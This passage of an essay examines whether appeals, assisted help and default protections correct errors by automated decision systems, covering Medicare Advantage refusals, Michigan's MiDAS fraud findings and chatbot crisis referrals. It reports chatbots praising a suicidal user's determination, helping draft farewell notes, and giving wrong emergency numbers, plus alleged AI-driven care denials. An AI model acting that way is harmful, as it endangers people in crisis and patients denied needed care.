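Refusals that nobody appealed would probably be reversed less often than appealed ones, because doctors have limited time and presumably fight for their strongest cases. Figures on care after a hospital stay fit this, though the kinds of care compared also differ in other ways. In KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), patients and doctors appealed 36% of refusals for long-term care hospitals and won 36% of the time. For skilled nursing facilities, they appealed only 18% and won 95% of the time. The trend over time suggests the opposite. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker,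 the success rate should have dropped. However, this trend is evidence about people who were close to appealing, and it shows little about those who would never have considered it.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer would then have decided correctly on the information it had, although the patient would have waited just as long. The figures also don't show how often AI was involved. Some insurers use it to review requests, but they report only totals to the government, with no breakdown by type of care or by how they reached their decisions.

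According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed. These figures cover only the largest insurers and weight each by its number of customers, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones, including the 80.7% reversal rate. A new federal rule makes insurers publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the number of appeals, the calculation above can't be repeated with these figures.

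### Nursing care after hospital

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness or operation. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those, so appeals overturned about one refusal in six.

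naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of those. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

KFF suggests why an insurer might lose almost every appeal and still not change how it makes the first decision. If the insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer lowers the star rating that Medicare gives its plan. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant them. It would then pay for 18 of every 100 patients it had refused and keep the savings on the other 82. It would be acting like Galanter's repeat player, which settles the cases it might lose. Neither KFF nor the inspector general shows that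 any insurer planned this, and missing documents could produce the same numbers. But if KFF's explanation is right, appeals would correct decisions for the patients who file without improving the insurer's later decisions, because the insurer gains nothing by learning from them.

Refusals harm even patients who win their appeals. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge for the hospital bed they wait in. The inspector general also found that insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Many nursing home residents are frail or have dementia, so the people refused most often are probably poorly placed to appeal.

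In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over the role of AI in these refusals. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth tool that uses a patient's mobility, cognition and ability to manage daily tasks to help plan recovery. The families allege that it overrode doctors and led the insurer to refuse necessary care. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, says that physicians make these decisions, not AI. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over its documents about nH Predict, though not the source code. The judge mentioned a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. The parties were still arguing the case in September, the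 date of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Patients who appealed won their own cases, but making the company produce evidence about the system took a court order.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using a program called MiDAS to catch people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The procedure around it could just as easily surround a modern model, and the judge set it out in detail in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*:

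1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with her employer's wage records. If they differed, it sent her a questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
2. She had 14 days to reply on paper or 10 days online. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had lied on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information.
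3. MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a bill for the benefits and a penalty of up to four times as much.
4. She had 30 days to appeal to a judge. The notices did not mention that she could appeal late if she had a good reason.
5. If she did nothing, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had her tax refunds diverted to the state. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

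A consultant had advised the agency to stop giving claimants the impression that the questionnaire was voluntary. The agency's new form did not warn them that failing to respond would count as fraud.

Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that MiDAS examined claims going back to 2007, and that the agency sent many findings to addresses people had left years before. The agency wrote to Kristen Mendyk in a town she had left, and letters came back marked "return to sender". Between 2014 and 2016 the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She says she learned of the findings only in 2017. Patti Jo Cahoo had chosen to be contacted by email. She admitted deleting the agency's messages because she had stopped claiming benefits, and she ended up owing a $28,380 penalty on top of $7,095 in benefits.

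The agency could fairly reply that both women had a duty to read their messages or keep their address up to date, and Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages by mistake. But people who have found a job have little reason to check a benefits account, and the procedure treated their failure to respond as an admission of guilt.

The 93% error rate comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), but accounts of the case, including Kohl's, often apply it to all the findings. The final review was larger, and more useful because it covered only findings that nobody had appealed. The table compares its results, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), with an earlier FOX 17 count (2015) of cases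 already waiting for a judge.

| Fraud findings | Cases the agency reviewed | Share it did not uphold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for a judge, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Never appealed, decided by the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, passed to a human investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People who never appealed a fraud finding by MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, had almost as good a case as people who did. If Medicare refusals were similar, the guess that unappealed refusals deserve reversal half as often as appealed ones would underestimate the insurers' errors. But the comparison is loose. MiDAS counted a failure to respond as guilt, so its errors hit strong and weak cases alike, whereas a doctor deciding which refusals to appeal knows a lot about each one.

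The agency says most of the people it cleared had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. They should have had to repay the benefits, so the decisions against them were wrong only in accusing and penalizing them.

The agency had few appeals to learn this from. It counted 4,955 findings that went through the appeals process and 62,784 that nobody appealed, an appeal rate of 7%. If that count leaves out the 8,500 cases the agency withdrew from the judges' queue in 2015, the rate could be as high as 18%. Many of the appeals sat in a backlog. Meanwhile, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). A manager might easily have taken that growth as a sign that the program was catching cheats.

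Appeals had not stopped the automatic findings by August 2015, when the agency switched them off after 22 months, amid lawsuits and press coverage. Kohl quotes the vendor's account that the state acted only when the problem "got to be a big enough issue in the papers." Nobody knows how much longer the findings would have continued without the journalists.

The remedies came slowly and had their own deadlines. To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to review its old fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists other promises, such as sending fraud findings by post as well as email. The review reversed 43,928 findings, about 70%, and the state refunded $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan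 reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% and banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy found by a computer.

The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of a separate class action. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court had ruled that only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part, which excluded those who had lost money in 2014. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, and it covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people accused, according to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Others had already received refunds.

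### Stopping collection while an appeal is open

Michigan's next dispute led to a remedy that requires less of the claimant. During the pandemic the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency asked many people to repay benefits, and some sued because it had demanded the money without first checking whether they had appealed. The settlement is worth $55 million and affects more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The agency also promised not to collect an overpayment until the claimant has used up her rights to appeal and has had a chance to ask for a waiver, for example because she can't afford to pay.

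She still has to file the appeal, but she no longer has to live on reduced wages while she waits. If the agency is slow, it now waits longer for its own money. For someone who gives up because she can't afford to wait for the hearing, this could help more than a clearer form.

The agency had made nearly the same promise about fraud cases in 2017. But pausing collection automatically requires software that can distinguish a finished case from one with an appeal still open. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy (MLPP), an advocacy group, the agency's software could not do this, so it went on collecting from both.

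The settlement also ended a court order that had frozen collections since 2022. Michigan Public's *Michigan unemployment agency to resume collecting jobless overpayments* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the state sent letters to about 350,000 people who it said owed a total of $2.7 billion. MLPP reports that the notices had disappeared from people's online accounts during the freeze, and many assumed the debt was gone too. By the time the letters came, most people had missed the deadline to appeal, though anyone who had never received the original notice could still appeal. Some people got a bill even though they had won their appeal years before. The law allowed three grounds for a waiver (hardship, the agency's own error and wrong wage information), but the agency had a form only for hardship and told its staff that the other two had to wait for new software.

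A Michigan law that took effect in July 2026 allows people to apply for waivers more often and combines some appeals into one hearing (The Alpena News, *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law*, 2026). The state's new unemployment computer system started on 9 November (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). The agency had said it would automate the handling of appeals. An auditor could start by checking whether the system distinguishes open appeals from closed ones.

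### Reporting a post

Social media companies similarly rely on complaints as a signal. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations, leaving more of the rest to users' reports. Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with little or no sight can use the reporting tools in *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*. They sat with 15 people in New Jersey while each tried six tasks on Facebook or X, such as reporting a hateful post and blocking the person who wrote it. All 15 used the iPhone's screen reader, which speaks what is on the screen as the user swipes from one item to the next.

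Only two of the 15 had used reporting or blocking before. Most knew that the tools existed but not where to find them. On Facebook, tapping "report" made a panel slide up at the bottom of the screen, but the screen reader stayed where it was and announced only "Dim background". Eight of the nine people who used Facebook ran into this at least once, and the ninth used a magnifier. On X, after someone had reported hate speech, the screen reader jumped straight to the "Done" button, past the options to mute or block the sender. One man pressed it without learning about those options.

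The study is small, and the barriers don't fully explain why people didn't report abuse, since some participants had never needed to report anyone. It also used placeholder text instead of real abuse and had no sighted comparison group. But the participants were fluent in English, and most had used a screen reader for years, so a newly blind person with an older phone would probably find the tools harder to use. If a platform measures abuse by the number of reports, abuse aimed at people who can't file a report will look rare.

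A complaint has much more force under the US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirements.

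The deadline addresses platforms that ignore complaints, but it applies only once someone has complained. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, a statement that the person did not consent, and enough information to find the image. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of her in a group she hasn't joined may not know it exists, and if she hears about it, she may not have the link. Under the rule on copies, she doesn't have to make a second request for the same picture, but she does for a new fake made from the same photo.

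The removal duty is only about six months old, and a count of removals can't show how well it works, because it leaves out people who never found the image or could not face describing it to a stranger. A survey asking people whether someone had posted such an image of them, and what they did about it, would reveal more. Critics of the law worry about the opposite error, that a false request could take down a lawful picture. The law gives the person who posted an image no guaranteed way to contest its removal, and a platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to remove the image rather than investigate.

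### Rights to an explanation or a review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can give her side of the story, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

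The word "solely" leaves room for an organisation to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that giving her a formula isn't enough. Adding a person seems to help, but not enough. In Michigan, the agency still reversed 44% of the findings in cases an investigator had handled.

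Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to let someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's part in it, even if a human made the final choice. The right depends on the Act's high-risk category, which has been delayed to December 2027, so a benefits claimant can't count on it yet.

Colorado's legislature passed the most complete version in 2024. An organisation that uses AI in a decision about a job or a loan, for example, would have to give the reasons for a refusal, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This law is also the least settled of the three, since lawmakers later moved its start from February to June 2026 and kept arguing over whether to replace it with something narrower.

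A person has to make a request to use any of these rights, so the woman with the shared phone would face the same obstacles as with her appeal. If she did get an explanation, it would help her a good deal, because she would learn from it that she should mention the phone.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

There is still a good case for appeals. About 380,000 reversals in one year represent a lot of medical care, and each came from someone who knew something about the patient that the insurer had missed or ignored. Appeals can also reveal mistakes that no designer anticipated, and they add little work when people accept a decision. Software that drafts appeals may lead people to file more of them.

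Appeals may catch more wrong decisions when the next step doesn't depend on the person. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that rejects an appeal must send the case to the independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the marketplaces for individual insurance have no such automatic step. Insurers there reversed 47% and 43% of appealed refusals respectively in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of an outside review makes Medicare insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The programmes cover different patients and care, so the difference in reversal rates doesn't prove this.

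Michigan went further and reviewed findings without waiting for an appeal. Its review reversed almost nine times as many findings as had gone through the appeals process. Claimants didn't need to read better or find more time, because the agency had to start the review. But it took a lawsuit and pressure from a congressman to get the review done, and some people got the result nearly four years after the finding. Contact also remained a problem. When the agency looked at Mendyk's case again in 2016, the letter with the outcome came back undelivered. The agency had been able to find her wages, so it could presumably have asked the same employer for her address.

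An operator can review a sample of its decisions to learn whether it should reopen them all. An insurer could pick 400 unappealed refusals at random each year and have outside doctors review them. If those doctors would reverse 40% of all such refusals, the sample would show a rate between about 35% and 45%, which is enough to choose between the rows of the Medicare table. The reviewers would have to contact each patient's own doctor, because rereading the original file won't turn up a document missing from it. They should also not depend on the insurer for their next contract.

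Reviewing a sample corrects only the cases in it, so the insurer would need to commit in advance to a next step, such as reopening every refusal of the same kind if more than a fifth of the sample turn out to be wrong. Michigan did something similar, though it had not planned to. It reviewed 22,427 cases, found that 93% did not hold up, and then reviewed the rest.

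## Whether outside help closes the gap

An appeal can only correct a mistake if someone files it, so supporters of assistance would send someone to file it. Economists have tested this idea on benefits that people qualify for but do not claim. Their trials did not study harm from AI systems, but claiming a benefit involves much the same steps as appealing. A person has to open a letter, call an office, answer questions, find documents and wait.

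### Food aid by letter and by phone

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans on low incomes buy food. In 2012, 42% of eligible older people were enrolled, compared with 83% of everyone eligible. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) selected 31,888 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were not enrolled in SNAP but probably qualified because they received Medicaid, and randomly split them into three groups.

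One group got nothing. Another got a letter from the state saying that they probably qualified and should call its office. The last group got almost the same letter, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit. Its staff asked the questions by phone, filled in the application, advised on documents and dealt with the state afterwards. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

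| Within nine months | No letter | Letter only | Letter and help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rang the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Enrolled, among people who rang | – | 23% | 45% |
| Enrolled, among people who did not ring | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Help doubled callers' chance of getting the benefit, but the 70% who never called enrolled at the same rate as people who had received no letter. Some non-callers may not have qualified, since the state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, and others may not have wanted the benefit.

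The people who never called also looked needier than those who did. They were sicker, and fewer of them were white or spoke English as their main language. Those who enrolled because of either letter had higher incomes and better health than people who enrolled without one. Everyone in the trial was poor enough for Medicaid, but the help still missed many of those with the most to gain.

### Student aid at the tax office

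Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues worked with the tax firm H&R Block to offer help with the US student aid application in offices people were already visiting. The application has more than 100 questions, many of them about income that families have just reported for tax. The study covered 156 offices in Ohio and in Charlotte, North Carolina. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the sample as 26,162 people in its summary, *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*. All had family incomes below $45,000 and a family member aged 15 to 30 without a bachelor's degree.

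Some clients got a general brochure about college. Others got a printout showing how much aid they could expect and what nearby colleges charged. A third group got the printout and help from a tax adviser, whose software copied information from their tax returns into the aid form. The adviser then asked the remaining questions, and the whole process took about eight minutes.

The printout alone had no measurable effect, although it was personalized and handed over in person. Among students still supported by their parents, the adviser's help raised the share who applied for aid from 40% to 56% and the share who enrolled in college from 34% to 42%. Among self-supporting adults who had never been to college, it raised applications from 16% to 43%, but enrolment only from 9.5% to 11%.

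An evaluator who counted completed forms would have reported the greatest success in a group where few more people went to college. Counting appeals filed could mislead in the same way. If an adviser files 1,000 appeals and the reviewers confirm 950 of the scores, nearly all the help is wasted, so the useful measure is the number of people who got their money back.

The difference between the trials suggests that it matters who has to make contact first. In Pennsylvania the helper waited for a call, while in the tax offices the helper was already in the room. But the tax clients had managed to get to an office with their papers, and the woman with the shared phone would need a helper somewhere she already goes.

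### A helpline number

The outside help that chatbots offer most often is a crisis line number, shown when a user mentions suicide. Some US states now require companion chatbots to make such referrals. To call, a user needs a phone, somewhere private to talk, a service that covers their area in a language they speak, and the willingness to use it.

Willingness may be the hardest of these to supply. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a background paper for a workshop of AI companies and mental health specialists, reports that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will or expect a visit from the police. Others don't know that helplines exist. The paper comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. It deals mainly with English-language services in the United States, although 73%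 of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries.

Crisis services teach volunteers to ask whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. A chatbot that prints a number and ends the conversation doesn't try to persuade the person to accept help. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the policies on suicide risk that companies had published by February 2026. OpenAI described offering calming exercises and supportive replies along with a hotline. Anthropic described a banner that appears when software detects a risk, and Google described redirecting users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. DeepSeek had published no such policy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed a suicidal user directly to a person.

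A chatbot that refers someone to emergency care also has to give the right number. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent 29 chatbots, 24 of them built for mental health, a series of messages that began with low mood and ended with an imminent suicide attempt. They rated 14 of the chatbots inadequate, 15 marginal and none adequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). One chatbot praised the user's determination. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the numbers were American, and that only just over half of the apps gave the right one even after the researchers told them where the user was.

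A wrong number is a fault in the system, so developers can correct it without asking anything more of the user. The study appeared in August 2025 and used one script, so its scores are weak evidence about the newest models.

Newer models have improved, but they can still refer a user to help while contributing to the harm the referral is meant to prevent. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations in which a language model played a user who was suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study*, published in August 2026, reports the results. Leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly. Most would still help with a farewell note or similar task when the user's distress should have been clear, sometimes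 in the same reply that urged the user to seek support. That reply would pass a test that only checks whether a hotline number appears.

### How many people call

Little is known about what people do after a chatbot gives them a crisis line number. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The chatbot companies hold the data on clicks to those services. Among adults, the best evidence is a survey of people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line after the chatbot referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

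*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had already chosen a chatbot and who tended to prefer AI to human help at that moment. It can't show how many people in general would call a crisis line, and it may have missed people who saw a number, called it and never thought of the chatbot again. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which answers people in crisis by text message and so has an interest in better referrals. They say text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, but they acknowledge that there isn't enough evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

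A developer can also have a person phone the user. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this worked with Sona, a mental health chatbot. When a user reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, an alert went to a team of counsellors, who called after 11 minutes on average. The counsellors reached 25 of the 81 people flagged, or 31%. They emailed crisis resources to the other 56, two of whom acknowledged the message.

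In a later group, software also checked the conversations for signs of risk, and counsellors could send text messages. The counsellors reached 73 of 172 people, or 42%. The texts may explain the rise, but the researchers had also recruited people with worse symptoms, who might have been more willing to talk.

Conditions were favourable for reaching people, since everyone spoke English, owned a smartphone and had either a job or health insurance, and the app had warned them that someone might ring. In the first group, 48 of the 56 users whom the counsellors never reached kept chatting with Sona. Much of the help went to people who already had mental health care, who made up 72% of those reached in the first group and at least 60% in the second.

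In the study's most serious case, a user ignored calls, emails and texts after the first alert, then answered a text a month later and described a concrete suicide plan. A counsellor called the county crisis service, and police visited the user, who denied any intent to die. The team learned of the plan only because it kept trying to reach the user, but some people avoid helplines because they don't want a visit from the police.

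A warm handoff, in which one helper stays with the person until the next takes over, would remove the need to call. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which it worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Nobody has yet shown that a warm handoff from a chatbot works. According to Zuromski and colleagues, some platforms now let users contact a hotline from inside the chat, so they don't have to dial, but they still have to decide to make contact. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists users who don't want to be handed over to a human among companies' unsolved problems.

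### Software that acts for the person

In the Ohio tax offices, software copied the figures and a person asked the questions. Current AI models can do both, and several companies and volunteers use them to write appeals for American patients whose insurers have refused care. Claimable, which sells such appeals, has reported that more than 80% of them succeed.

That figure comes from the vendor, and even if it is exact, it does not show that the software helped. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, regardless of who wrote the appeal letter. Other insurers reverse a smaller share, so the comparison depends on which insurers a company's patients have.

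The bigger gain would come from appeals that nobody would otherwise have filed. Patients and doctors appeal between 11 and 12 of every 100 Medicare Advantage refusals and win about 9. If a free tool doubled the number of appeals and the extra ones succeeded half as often, patients would win about 14 instead of 9, but the overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 60%. A company that advertises its success rate therefore has a reason to turn away doubtful cases, including those of some patients who most need help.

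DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, and its founder said the next year that it had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases. The company later marketed it as a "robot lawyer." In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software's work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case. The parking figure may well be right, since parking appeals are short and follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that the software could do harder legal work.

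For people who cannot read, the most useful tool might be one that speaks. In Lahore, factory workers became warier of an app after hearing an Urdu summary of its privacy policy and seeing pictures of what could go wrong. But someone who relies on a summary of a letter because she cannot read it has no way to notice that the summary is wrong. Chatbots have given Polish users American emergency numbers, and the same kind of mistake, a confident answer that is correct somewhere else, would ruin an appeal.

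A developer could test before release whether the tool's explanations help people understand official letters. The developer could take 200 real letters, have the tool explain each one aloud to someone with low literacy, and ask her what the agency had decided, what she could do and by when. Wrong answers could come from the tool's errors or her misunderstandings, and either could lose her an appeal.

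### Cost, dependence and who gets helped

Help by phone costs more than a letter alone. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that each extra person enrolled cost roughly $20 with the letter alone and $60 with the letter and help. Each person enrolled by the help who would not have enrolled with the letter alone therefore cost a little under $90. J-PAL's *The Impact of Informational Mailings on SNAP Enrollment in the United States* puts benefits at about $1,300 a year for each new enrollee. The state also spent about $240 processing each application, more than the help cost. The tax-office help cost $88 per client, or $1,100 for each dependent student and $5,833 for each self-supporting adult who went to college because of it.

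A fault in an AI system may be harder to justify on these terms, because a helper must deal with many people who turn out not to need help. Of the 22 flagged people in the first Sona group who agreed to a full screening, seven showed some past or recent risk and none was in immediate danger. An AI assistant would reduce the cost of each conversation, but someone would still have to review every extra appeal.

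Relying on a helper is risky when the helper can disappear or fail. Benefits Data Trust closed in 2024, eight years after the trial. A state that had built its programme around such an organisation would have had to find another one or leave people with only the letter. People can also come to depend on chatbots, and a user who feels understood may put off seeking other help. Zuromski and colleagues raise this danger for suicidal teenagers, and cite a test in which chatbots gave high ratings to warm-sounding replies that specialists judged clinically inappropriate. However, 3% of student users in one survey said that an AI companion had kept them from attempting suicide. These are self-reports, and the same people might have found other support, but a rule that made the chatbot end such conversations could take away something that mattered to them.

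The most damaging objection is that help reaches the better-off first. The Pennsylvania results support this, as do, more weakly, the Sona figures on people already in care. The tax-office results suggest that who gets help first depends on where it is offered, because applications rose most among the adults who had been least likely to apply. AI may sometimes reverse the usual order. Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health support, and Zuromski and colleagues cite a finding that Black youth are five times as likely as white youth to do so. Black Americans have long been less likely to receive mental health treatment, so chatbots may reach people whom clinics miss. Whether chatbots help them is unknown.

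### A trial on an AI harm

A decisive trial would start with people whom an automated system had cut off from a benefit. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups from the agency's records before anyone contacted them, so that the results include people who never open the letter. The first group would get the usual notice. The second would get the notice with an adviser's phone number, and the third would get it with the number of a free voice line where an AI assistant explains the letter and drafts the appeal. An adviser would call, text and then visit people in the fourth group, and would file the appeal for anyone who agreed.

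Independent reviewers would then examine every case, including those that nobody appealed, and restore the money wherever the agency had been wrong. The researchers would learn how many people in each group had been wrongly cut off and how many of those errors the help had already corrected. Nobody in the trial would permanently lose a benefit because of a mistake the researchers could have found.

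Suppose the usual notice gets the money back for 5% of wrongly cut-off people who share phones or read with difficulty, as in the invented benefits case. To detect a rise to 10% with outside help, researchers would need about 430 such people in each group. If a quarter of the decisions were wrong, they would have to follow about 1,700 cut-off people per group from these households alone. They would also have to record the helpers' mistakes, such as missed deadlines and appeals that revealed something the person wanted kept private.

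If the AI voice line did as well as the visiting adviser, the objection about cost would be much weaker. If only the visits worked, an agency would have to compare their cost with the cost of correcting its own decisions without being asked. If every form of help still failed most of these households, the case for relying on assistance would fail for the people who need it most.

Helpline referrals need their own trial inside a chatbot, because withholding the number from suicidal users would be unethical. Everyone would see the correct local number. Some would also get a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor, and others a chatbot that asks what makes them reluctant to call and responds to that fear. Zuromski and colleagues point out that programmes taking this second approach have shown promise outside chatbots. The crisis service would record which users made contact,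 and a week later clinicians would ask willing users how they were, including those who had never called.

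## What protection by default achieves and what it costs

A default protection doesn't require the person to pick up the phone or trust a stranger, as even free help does. The best evidence on such measures comes from public health, where researchers have long worried that campaigns asking people to change their habits mostly help those who are already well off.

### Agentic demand

In public health, "agentic demand" means what a measure requires of people, from "agency", the capacity to act. Advice to get off the bus a stop early has a high agentic demand because a person must understand it, remember it on the way home, have time for the walk and keep it up for years. When a manufacturer puts less salt in its snacks, people benefit just by eating what they always ate.

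The MRC Epidemiology Unit's *The Demand of Population Health Interventions (Depth) tool*, from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, classifies measures by three questions:

1. Do people come across the measure in their normal day (passive exposure), or must they do something new to meet it (active exposure)?
2. Does it work through knowledge and skills, social norms, money, the physical or digital surroundings, or medicine?
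3. Must people respond to it deliberately (active engagement), or does it work even if they are unaware of it (passive engagement)?

The answers combine into 20 categories. The Cambridge team designed them for diet and exercise, but they also fit many AI safeguards, as the last column shows.

| Health measure | Exposure | Works through | Engagement | Similar AI safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
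| Online diary of fruit and vegetables eaten | Active | Knowledge and skills | Active | A course on spotting chatbot errors |
| Health advice in a church bulletin | Passive | Knowledge and skills | Active | A warning under a chatbot's answers |
| Ad blocker that a person installs | Active | Digital surroundings | Passive | An opt-out from AI training |
| Smaller sugary drinks in schools | Passive | Physical surroundings | Passive | A filter that the developer applies for everyone |

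The team applied the framework to studies that had reported results separately for richer and poorer people. They could identify the parts of 26 interventions and classified 115 of them. More than half relied on knowledge, and only 18 engaged people passively. Information measures often widened the gap between richer and poorer people, especially when people had to seek them out. Only three parts seemed to narrow it: a physical education policy across a Canadian province, a tax on sugary drinks, and a community coalition that promoted exercise.

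The MRC Epidemiology Unit warns readers to treat the review as a feasibility study, since 15 of the 20 categories had too little evidence for any conclusion. The counting method also weakens the review. An intervention could have as many as 24 parts, but its study reported a single result, so the team credited every part with that result. One disappointing campaign with many leaflets could therefore make information look less effective than it is. The review is fair evidence against relying on information, but it included too few defaults to show that they work better.

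*What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "intervention-generated inequalities" for gaps that open because a measure helps advantaged people more. This overview of earlier reviews found some evidence that media campaigns widen gaps and that higher tobacco prices narrow them. It also lists workplace smoking bans among the measures that may widen gaps. A ban requires little of each worker, but it doesn't protect people whose workplaces don't have one.

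*Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 newer reviews and concluded more firmly that low-demand measures, such as welfare reform, housing support and legislation, reduced inequality most consistently. High-demand measures could widen it unless they were tailored to disadvantaged people. Only three of the 35 reviews were rated high quality. Whether a measure is low-demand also depends on whether one counts the effort of applying for it. A cash benefit helps without much effort once it arrives, but many older Pennsylvanians who qualified for food aid never applied for it.

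Research on exercise shows that how little a programme demands of people isn't the only thing that matters. Spiers, Mcgarrigle and colleagues (2026), in *Which population-level interventions promote physical activity equitably across socioeconomic groups?*, found 12 studies, and only two of the programmes in them helped disadvantaged people with little risk of widening the gap between groups. One gave free access to gyms and swimming pools, which people still had to visit. *The impact of public policy on socioeconomic equity in physical activity* counts changes to urban design as low-demand, yet their effects on inequality were inconsistent. For example, people can use a new cycle path without filling in a form, but it may not run near disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

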